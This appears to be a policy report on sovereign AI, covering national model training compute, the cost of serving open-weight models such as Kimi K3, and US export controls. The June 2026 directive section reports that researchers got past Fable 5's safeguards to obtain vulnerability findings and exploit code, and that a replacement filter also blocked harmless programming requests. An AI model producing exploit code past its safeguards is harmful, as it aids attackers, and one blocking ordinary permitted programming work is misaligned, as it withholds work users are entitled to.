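South Korea has had several teams compete to build national models. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, leads one of the teams and has produced two models from scratch. One of these, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. CNAS's index records that the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, using 1,024 to 1,536 H200s that it had bought itself. The training took about 2,000 zettaFLOP. The government contributed funding but has not disclosed how much.

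SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the engineers had 512 B200s for about 70 days, estimated how many operations those could perform in that time, and designed the successor, A.X K2, to fit. The model has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, the same number as in its predecessor. Pretraining on 8.2 trillion tokens took about 1,600 zettaFLOP. Each chip averaged 0.52 petaFLOPS, or 23 per cent of its 16-bit peak, although the team trained with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, the same cluster would need nearly twelve years for the reference run.

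Computing power was plainly a limit here. The team had 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but could use only half of it within the schedule. Using all of it would have taken 3,200 zettaFLOP and about 138 days. Even so, A.X K2 took fewer operations to train than A.X K1 and is better across the board, by more than 30 percentage points on some tests. SK Telecom attributes the improvement to stricter selection of the text and more examples of programming and tool use, and reports that the model equals or beats strong open-weight rivals in mathematics and Korean. More computing power would not have given the team much more Korean text to train on, because the first stage of training had already used 1.12 trillion of the 1.37 trillion tokens in its collection of Korean web pages, and languages with fewer speakers have even less text available.

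| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | ZettaFLOP | Chips | Share of reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 6,740 | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 6.7% |
| K2-V2 (UAE, 2025) | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 6,300 | H200 cluster | 6.3% |
| A.X K1 (South Korea, 2026) | 519 billion (33 billion) | 10 trillion | 2,000 | 1,024–1,536 H200s | 2.0% |
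| A.X K2 (South Korea, 2026) | 688 billion (33 billion) | 8.2 trillion | 1,600 | 512 B200s | 1.6% |

In the second round of the Korean government's competition, in August 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The start-up Motif Technologies came first on the Artificial Analysis index but last overall, and was eliminated. Kim (2026), in Edaily, gives Motif's total as 65.8 points and SK Telecom's winning total as 70.6. The other two survivors, Upstage and LG AI Research, scored 69.9 and 69.0. With margins this narrow, a slightly different weighting could have changed the outcome. Still, a ministry that wants companies and public offices to use a model has good reason to ask for their opinions of it.

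The competition's original, harder target was about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that officials now admit those models have advanced too fast for that, especially since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The ministry has kept the competition going, partly to preserve the skills the teams have built up, and now hopes to bring their models closer to the open-weight models used around the world. A separate programme for frontier models will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both, since companies and public bodies would switch to a frontier model if the new programme produced one.

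### How many countries are trying

CNAS tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, roughly 63 of which develop or adapt models. In June 2026, 21 projects were training below-frontier models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Because CNAS counts projects, a country with competing teams can appear more than once. The count is still growing. In India, for example, the start-up Soket AI is taking part in a government-led effort, according to *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* (김, 2026).

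Most countries with a model project adapt an open-weight model instead. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Adapting a model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. For one version of SEA-LION, AI Singapore trained Llama's 70-billion-parameter model on another 200 billion tokens, mainly to improve its command of Southeast Asian languages. This took about 84 zettaFLOP, an eightieth of what Apertus needed. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 12,800 GPU-hours on H200s and 63,360 on H100s for the work, which would cost about $275,000 at current rental prices. A state that mainly wants a model to handle its languages has to ask what training from scratch would add. The Swiss wanted control over all the training data, which they could not have gained by adapting an existing model.

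Spending explains part of the pattern. According to CNAS, ten countries account for about 90 per cent of disclosed sovereign AI investment, and few others have totals above a few hundred million dollars. These totals include announced funding as well as money already spent, so actual spending may be lower. A few hundred million dollars would pay for a project on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, estimated earlier at $100–230 million, but not for the reference run with its experiments, at $1.0–2.3 billion. The models smaller states have published are the size one would expect from such budgets.

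### How far computing power was the limit

SK Telecom's unused text is the clearest evidence that a lack of computing power held a project back. The Swiss case is further evidence, because Apertus already takes a large share of the country's public computing, and Ibrahim reports that not everyone there agrees it should. A second run of that size each year would mean turning away more of the other researchers who use Alps, and a run fifteen times larger would take too long on that machine to be useful.

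Other evidence suggests that more chips alone would have helped less than a ministry might hope. A.X K2 improved on its predecessor with fewer training operations, and K2-V2 and Apertus perform very differently despite using the same number. The Emirates had more money than most, but still fell just as far below the reference run. Engineers, access to chips and the university's research aims could each explain this, but published information isn't enough to separate their effects.

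As with distillation at the leading companies, the zettaFLOP figures for K2-V2 and A.X K2 leave out computation by other developers, whose open models generated some of the text that both were trained on. A state that copied these projects could also use such text, but it would be wrong to conclude that 1,600 or 6,300 zettaFLOP is enough to build a similar model without it.

These cases also don't show what a small state would get from 100,000 zettaFLOP of training. The closest used about a fifteenth of that, and successes are overrepresented because teams write long technical reports about models they release but seldom about runs they abandon. South Korea's new programme may provide the first real test. Its $3.5 billion is more than the estimated cost of buying the machine for the reference run and operating it with a full team for several years. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants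 the government to say first what it means by a frontier model and how long it expects to take, since the frontier will have moved by next year.

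## What it takes to run a frontier model for a country

A government that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training but still needs a machine to run it. The machine must be large enough to run one copy of the model, and how much larger it must be depends on how many people use the model and what they do with it. Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, is a useful example because several companies have published detailed tests of it. It is an earlier version of K3.1 Pro, which now leads the open-weight models. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token.

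### From a prompt to an answer

Before a server answers requests, it copies the weights from disk into the chips' fast memory, where they stay. Each request then goes through two stages, prefill and decoding, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models in detail. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens together and store intermediate results. During decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the weights again, along with the stored results for the whole conversation so far.

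Prefill keeps the chips busy with arithmetic because each weight they read from memory applies to thousands of tokens. During decoding, each weight applies to only one new token per conversation, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. Operators therefore answer many users at once, using each reading of the weights for all of them.

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model with 1 trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second:

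500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

Each decoding step takes this long whether the rack is writing for one user or several hundred. A user with an 8,000-token prompt adds about 0.28 gigabytes of stored results, which take only 0.0005 milliseconds to read, so total output keeps rising until about 870 people are using the rack at once. After that, the rack's arithmetic speed is the limit, and more users slow everyone down without raising total output. With 25,000-token prompts, the rack reaches this limit at 130 users.

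Real machines fall short of this, partly because of delays between chips. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs, the model fit best when it assumed that chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed. The estimate for the rack fell from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens a second.

Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost time. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its weights less often. On 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, this raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

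### The smallest machine for one copy

Moonshot distributes its 2.8-trillion-parameter model as a file of about 1.56 terabytes, by the cloud company Lambda's count. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 20 of them. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on 18 H100s, but some parts of the model, including those that relate tokens to one another, stay at higher precision.

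Twenty H100s still won't work, because the usual way of splitting the model gives every chip an equal share. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains that the number of chips has to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. Sixteen divides both, but 16 chips have too little memory, and the next number that divides both is 32. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for another open-source program, also gives 32 for H100s, and smaller numbers for newer chips. The rents below use the late-November prices quoted earlier.

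| Machine | Total memory (terabytes) | Left after the weights (terabytes) | Rent per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 16 H200s | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 64 B300s | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.1 |

The memory left over limits the number of conversations. In most models, the stored results grow with every token. To reduce this growth, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size, and only the other 24 store something for each token. The dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* imply that the summaries take up about 0.2 gigabytes in total, at 16 bits per number, and that the other layers add about 14 kilobytes per token, at 8 bits. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would then occupy about 2 gigabytes, compared with 4.5 in Kimi K2.6, and a conversation of a million tokens would occupy about 15 in Kimi K3.

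In practice a conversation takes more than that, because the software keeps several copies of the fixed part so that later requests can reuse them. In SGLang's tests, a machine with eight B300s could handle at most 101 requests at once, or 68 with speculative decoding. A ministry could start with one such server, but it would have no spare if it failed.

In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends a much larger installation, with 64 or more chips joined by very fast links. At the earlier cost of $31,000–55,000 per H100-equivalent, which includes the building, 64 B300s would cost about $5–9 million and eight would cost about $0.6–1.1 million. The real prices may be higher, because the B300's extra memory makes it more expensive than its arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

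### How much a population would use

At 2 operations per active parameter, Kimi K3 needs 208 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. Suppose that a million people use 100,000 tokens a day each. That is about eleven requests with an 8,000-token prompt, such as a long document, and a 1,000-token answer:

1,000,000 × 100,000 × 208 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 operations, or 21 zettaFLOP a day

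An H100 at 15 per cent utilisation completes 0.013 zettaFLOP a day, so the service would need about 1,600 of them. This calculation uses the H100's dense 16-bit speed because the chip can't do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers directly. Amazon's Ergo, which has about half as many active parameters, would need about 850 H100s for the same use. The reference training run needs 1,000 zettaFLOP a day, almost fifty times as much as serving these million people.

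This average is based on even use around the clock. Most people in one country are awake at the same time, and a national service, unlike a global company, doesn't have customers on other continents to use its chips at night. If the busiest hour has twice the average load, the country needs 3,200 H100s to avoid making people wait. It could use the spare capacity at night for non-urgent work, such as translating archives.

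Someone who only asks a chatbot a few short questions might use 10,000 tokens a day, a tenth of the first assumption. Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, increase demand. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agent work now dominates the traffic on commercial inference machines.

Meta provides a rough measure of heavy use. According to Epoch AI, its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. If they used 25 tokens of input for each token of output, as Epoch AI assumes, about 0.9 million of the 24 million were output. Most of the input was probably repeated text, because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step.

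A server can reuse stored results for the repeated part of the input. Moonshot AI reports that its own service reuses results for more than 90 per cent of the input in coding, and Quilici and colleagues report more than 95 per cent in their test of coding agents. With 90 per cent reuse, the model would have to process about 3.2 million tokens a day for each Meta employee, slightly more than one agent would produce by writing 35 tokens a second around the clock.

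| Daily use per person | Tokens processed | ZettaFLOP a day per million people | H100s, average | H100s, busiest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat | 10,000 | 2.1 | 160 | 320 |
| Regular use | 100,000 | 21 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5% as heavy as Meta's staff, the rest light chat | 168,000 on average | 35 | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| Everyone as heavy as Meta's staff | 3.2 million | 660 | 51,000 | 102,000 |

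In the third row, the heaviest 5 per cent of users account for 94 per cent of the load. For a planner, the number of programmers and analysts who will use agents therefore matters much more than the number of citizens who will ask an occasional question. Meta may be an extreme case, since few companies have as many programmers or as much computing power of their own. But Epoch AI also mentions reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

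Demand is also growing, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's demand for tokens has been rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them has been rising 3.4-fold. It considers the demand estimate highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. Still, a machine sized for demand at the time a ministry orders it could be too small by the time it opens.

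A state can reduce the load by sending simple requests to a smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, which Ticino uses for translation, takes a thirteenth as many operations per token as Kimi K3. A model of that size would be enough for many routine tasks.

### Why zettaFLOPS is a poor measure of this capacity

These estimates assume 15 per cent utilisation, a compromise between widely different results. The table compares the arithmetic each chip performed in published tests of Kimi K3 with the chip's dense 16-bit peak.

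| Test | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for one user, without speculative decoding (vLLM) | 16 GB300s | 7 | 0.06% |
| Reading and writing, 32 requests at once (Lambda) | 16 B200s | 93 | 0.9% |
| Large installation set up for maximum output (SGLang) | 64 chips with 288 gigabytes each | about 3,000 | about 25% |
| Reading prompts only (SGLang) | 16 GB200s | 4,550 | 38% |

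The million regular users described above need an average of 1.2 million tokens a second. At the rate of the 64-chip installation, about 390 chips could supply that. At the rate in Lambda's test, it would take 12,400 B200s. That is equivalent to about 28,000 H100s, nearly as large as the machine for the reference run. The tests don't measure quite the same thing. Lambda's machine could probably have handled more requests at once, and SGLang cautions that it has not fully tested its large configurations with the final weights. Even so, two countries with the same number of zettaFLOPS could serve very different numbers of people.

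Users notice these differences as delays. In Lambda's test, each user received about 9 tokens a second, and the first token took 9 seconds to arrive on average. For the slowest one per cent of requests, it took 80 seconds or more. An official waiting for a summary might tolerate these delays, but an agent that calls the model a hundred times would be very slow.

The links between chips matter as much as memory. When 64 chips share the model's experts, each chip has fewer weights to read and more room for conversations, but on a slow network the traffic between chips can cancel the gain. According to vLLM, splitting each calculation among a few chips gives individual users fast answers but low total output, while spreading the experts over many chips raises total output but can slow each user down. If a ministry bought eight separate eight-chip servers, they would have the same nominal speed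 as one 64-chip installation but would probably serve fewer people.

Newer chips can improve in some respects but not others. A GB300 rack does 4-bit arithmetic 50 per cent faster than a GB200 rack and has about 54 per cent more memory, but it reads that memory at the same rate. It can hold more conversations in memory, but it doesn't generate text any faster when memory speed is the limit.

Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for these differences. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) describes it as comparing chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit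 of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

A state that counts its machines in H100-equivalents may underestimate what new chips can do for its users and overestimate what a cheap batch of old ones can do. Before buying, it would do better to ask suppliers to run the chosen model on the machines they are offering, with prompts as long as its officials would use, and to compare tokens per second at an acceptable delay.

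### A secure service for government

Woodward and Rogoyski count control over inference among the forms of sovereignty within reach of states with little existing capability. The computing power needed depends on how many officials use the service and whether they use agents. If 50,000 officials each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, the work takes about 1 zettaFLOP, which 240 H100s could complete in that time. Doubling that number to handle the busiest hour, and again to equip a second site in case the first fails, brings the total to 960, enough to run 30 copies of Kimi K3.

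If a fifth of the officials used agents as heavily as Meta's staff, the load would be seven times as large. The estimates below again assume that an H100 costs $31,000–55,000 to buy or $2.95 an hour to rent, and needs 1.0 to 1.9 kilowatts of power.

| Service | H100s | Purchase | Rent per year | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with two copies of the model | 64 | $2.0–3.5 million | $1.7 million | 0.1 |
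| 50,000 officials, regular use | 960 | $30–53 million | $25 million | 1–2 |
| 50,000 officials, a fifth of them using agents heavily | 6,800 | $210–375 million | $180 million | 7–13 |
| 5 million people, 5% of them heavy users | 27,000 | $0.8–1.5 billion | $700 million | 27–51 |

The purchase prices exclude staff. A team of 50 engineers and security specialists at $150,000 each would add $7.5 million a year, which is more than the pilot's hardware costs but a modest part of the cost of the larger services. The third service would need fewer chips if the agents ran through the night instead of only in office hours. Even Rwanda could afford the first two services. It could buy the machine for 50,000 officials with less than two fifths of the $140 million research budget assumed earlier.

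Paying a provider by the token is usually cheaper than running the model on rented chips. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output, so a regular user would cost about 43 cents a working day, or $108 a year. Renting eight B300s costs about as much as buying tokens for 7,000 such users. To serve that many in office hours, each chip would have to process roughly 3,000 tokens a second, the rate SGLang reached with a much larger installation set up for maximum output. A small government server will normally be much less efficient, so the state pays a premium to keep its data in the country and control the service.

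That premium may be reasonable for tax files, police work or diplomatic papers. *Compute*, a World Bank chapter on access to computing power, notes that buying machines tends to suit organisations with strict legal obligations and steady, predictable workloads, while renting suits those whose needs change quickly. A government could sensibly own enough chips for its confidential work and rent capacity for the rest.

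### Serving the whole economy

In the last row of the table, a country of five million people, with one in twenty using agents heavily, would need 27,000 H100s at the busiest hour. That is nearly the size of the reference run's machine, and the country would need it every day of the year. Training a model is therefore not necessarily a larger burden than running it. A country that trained its own model would still need a second machine of similar size to serve its population, or would have to stop training while the first machine did so.

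The machine runs many independent copies of the model, so unlike a training cluster, it can span several cities. Newer chips can work alongside old ones, and if part of the machine fails, users elsewhere may notice only a longer wait.

The public doesn't have to rely on a single national service, since companies can rent chips, use foreign services or run smaller models on their own computers. According to the World Bank, a domestic data centre needs large local demand, affordable energy and good networks, and many poorer countries lack both the demand and the infrastructure. Where demand is low, the chips would sit idle for much of the day, and each answer would cost more.

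If the state wanted to recover its costs by selling access to companies, it would have to check the model's licence first. Lambda describes Kimi K3's licence as similar to the permissive MIT licence, but with an additional clause on offering the model as a service, so it may suit a ministry's internal use but not a national provider.

### Hosting a closed model in the country

Some governments would rather have a closed model from a leading company running in a data centre on their own territory. This is riskier for the developer than serving the country from abroad, because the weights fit on a few ordinary disks, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. The developer would therefore want to prevent the host from reading the weights, and would probably insist on controlling updates and knowing who uses the model.

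Encryption can provide some of that protection. In "confidential computing", the chip keeps the model encrypted while it is in use and releases the keys only to approved software, so the people who run the building can't simply copy the file. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings, including servers with no connection to the internet. Several Singaporean government agencies were among the early users. A state that accepts this arrangement controls its data and the electricity, but it can't inspect the weights or adapt the model freely.

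In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a less isolated arrangement for Germany's public sector. It was to run in data centres in Germany, operated by SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud with Microsoft's technology. SAP planned to expand them to 4,000 AI chips, about as many as in Abu Dhabi's government cloud. Keeping the chips in Germany under a German operator addresses worries about where the data goes, but the model and much of the software still come from American companies.

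An American developer may also need its government's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. According to McCandlish, most 2026 Claude models would have been below that threshold anyway.

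The law that allowed the rule is still in force, and the Commerce Department used it in June 2026 to require a licence before Anthropic could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The order covered transfers within another country as well as exports to it, so it would have applied to a copy in a foreign data centre. A later letter exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. A government negotiating to host a closed model would want a similar written exemption before building the data centre.

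The technical design determines what happens if permission is later withdrawn. A service that depends on the developer's servers abroad can stop within hours. A copy on disconnected machines could keep running if it doesn't need regular new keys from the developer, but it would no longer receive updates and gradually fall behind the frontier.

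## Who can withhold chips and models

The United States can withhold both chips and models, even from a country that has the money, power supply and engineers to use them. Its export rules cover Nvidia's chips wherever they are made or sold. In June 2026 it used its export-control powers to cut off foreign users from two of the world's most capable models within hours.

### Chips

The broadest American attempt to ration AI chips never took full effect. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its "AI diffusion" rule. The rule exempted a short list of close allies and capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with more for data-centre operators that the US government had vetted. The cap would have applied to Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore. It would have allowed the 29,000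 H100s for the reference run, but not another 27,000 to serve five million people.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). For the next eighteen months, the buyer's identity mattered most. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence wherever they took delivery.

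A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed most of the diffusion rule and made licensing depend on destination again. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that chips sent there will be diverted. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for countries that Washington lists over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. Estonia is on none of these lists, so it can order chips for its ministries without a licence based on destination.

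Of the three countries compared earlier, only Singapore could afford the reference run, and it now needs American permission to buy the machine. Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Brazil could afford the 1,300 H100s for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size but would also need a licence. According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Singapore more easily than the Singaporean government can.

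The rule's other main part concerns Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre, in any country, that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 in 8-bit format:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so 12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

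With that many chips, a team as good as DeepSeek's could train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. The limit applies to an operator's linked sites combined. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

A small state that hoped to pay for its machine by renting out spare computing time would have to account for this limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the American control also applies when an owner changes how it uses the chips after import, and when a manufacturer in another country has built them into its own servers. Stan adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

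The rules are also hard to predict. BIS (2026) credited the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes export rules itself. A large AI site can take years to build, so the rules could change between the start of construction and the chip order. A refusal to supply chips would take effect slowly because installed chips keep working, whereas access to a model over the internet can end the same day.

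### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report.

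On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order to obtain a licence for foreign users of either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight family. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, the order withheld little from an attacker who already had Moonshot's model weights.

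On 26 June, a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. By then Anthropic was training a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it disappeared. Mythos at first returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for its foreign partners.

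Under the government's conditions, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and work with officials on how it releases current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if the company failed to do so or circumstances changed.

### What the directive established

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Before this order, it had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

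Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims in the letter: that a model is itself a controlled technology, whereas the diffusion rule had covered only weights, and that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but that question was left open when the controls were lifted.

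The legal doubts did not help foreign users in June, because Anthropic complied the same day and a lawsuit takes much longer than 19 days. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy either, and they recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access. These would have to come from the American government, since Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Even a government guarantee might be revocable, as the permission of 30 June is.

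Governments also have little public information for judging the risk. The November rule deleted the export classification for model weights, so the control most likely to affect a foreign user is now a letter that the US government sends to one company and need not publish. In August, officials reportedly completed a framework for releasing frontier models but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework is officially voluntary, but in late June another American developer had already limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

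### How allied governments reacted

Many European politicians took the shutdown as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. It also quotes the British MP Al Carns, who complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who called AI capability the central question for national defence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

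Governments first tried to get their access back. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than a hundred senior American and allied cybersecurity experts also asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

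Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the allies misread the order. In his view, it served a domestic cybersecurity purpose, and officials chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. The details support him, since the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States and in practice shut out Americans. But this is little reassurance to allies, because if Washington cut them off without considering them, good relations with it would not have protected them.

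The immediate damage was limited because Fable had been available for only three days, too short for a hospital to come to depend on it, and older Claude models still worked. A later order could come after users have relied on a model for a year, or could cover all of a company's models.

The European Commission had already proposed laws on 3 June to reduce the EU's dependence. They aim to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, as part of a package with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission has not settled how to finance this. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. Data centres alone would not have restored access to Fable, because only Anthropic held its weights.

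### Open weights as a fallback

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington or the developer decides, because nobody can recall the file. It needs a stored copy and a machine to run it on, though a single eight-chip server can be enough for a pilot. It also needs to test its applications on the model beforehand, since software tuned for Claude may not work as well with Kimi.

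Estimates of how far the open-weight models a country could fall back on lag the best closed models range from about three months to seven. The shortest comes from Raschka's overall comparison, described earlier. The longest comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which looks only at cybersecurity. Mozilla reports two figures in between.

| What the estimate compares | Source | Lag |
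|---|---|---|
| Overall scores, best open-weight model | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Overall scores, best American open-weight model | Raschka, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's capability index, average gap | Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The task-length figure uses data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by how long a task would take a person. A model's "horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon of closed models has doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

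2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long.

Mozilla finds that either an open or a closed model is adequate for work that would take a person less than eight hours. The time horizon of open models has doubled faster than that of closed models, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the projection is risky because open developers learn partly from the closed models they are trying to match.

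Converting a difference in scores into months is also uncertain. The average gap on Epoch AI's index is 8 points, which Mozilla gives as about four months. It would be nearly seven months at the rate Epoch AI calculated for the frontier, 14 points a year. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of tests for all models, because tests become outdated. Open and closed models may both score close to the maximum on an old test, which makes the gap seem to vanish. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless consider Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

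When Fable's filters block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the index that Mozilla uses scores this combination. The scores fairly measure what a customer gets, but they may understate the unfiltered model's lead.

Most government work would suffer little from a few months' lag. A ministry that had switched to an open-weight model during the 19 days in June would have lost some quality, but only for those days. If it lost closed models permanently, it would stay several months behind for as long as developers kept releasing new open-weight models.

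### The cybersecurity gap

The lag matters most in cybersecurity, because defenders may face attackers with newer models. In July 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly reported that Kimi K3 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any earlier open-weight model, but well behind the best closed ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about halfway on average and rarely finished, while the strongest closed models finished in most attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

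The institutes had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. The overall cyber score also comes from a single set of tests. Kimi K3 would help a state look for weaknesses in its own systems, but it would also be useful to anyone else who downloaded it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A government can fix many of those without a frontier model.

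### How the fallback could fail

Developers could stop releasing weights. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead, and a state that depends on one of them, such as Moonshot, has no right to its next model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the American and Chinese governments have the power and the will to decide who may use their countries' models, so Beijing could also end the supply. If releases stopped, a country's downloaded model would fall further behind the newest models each month.

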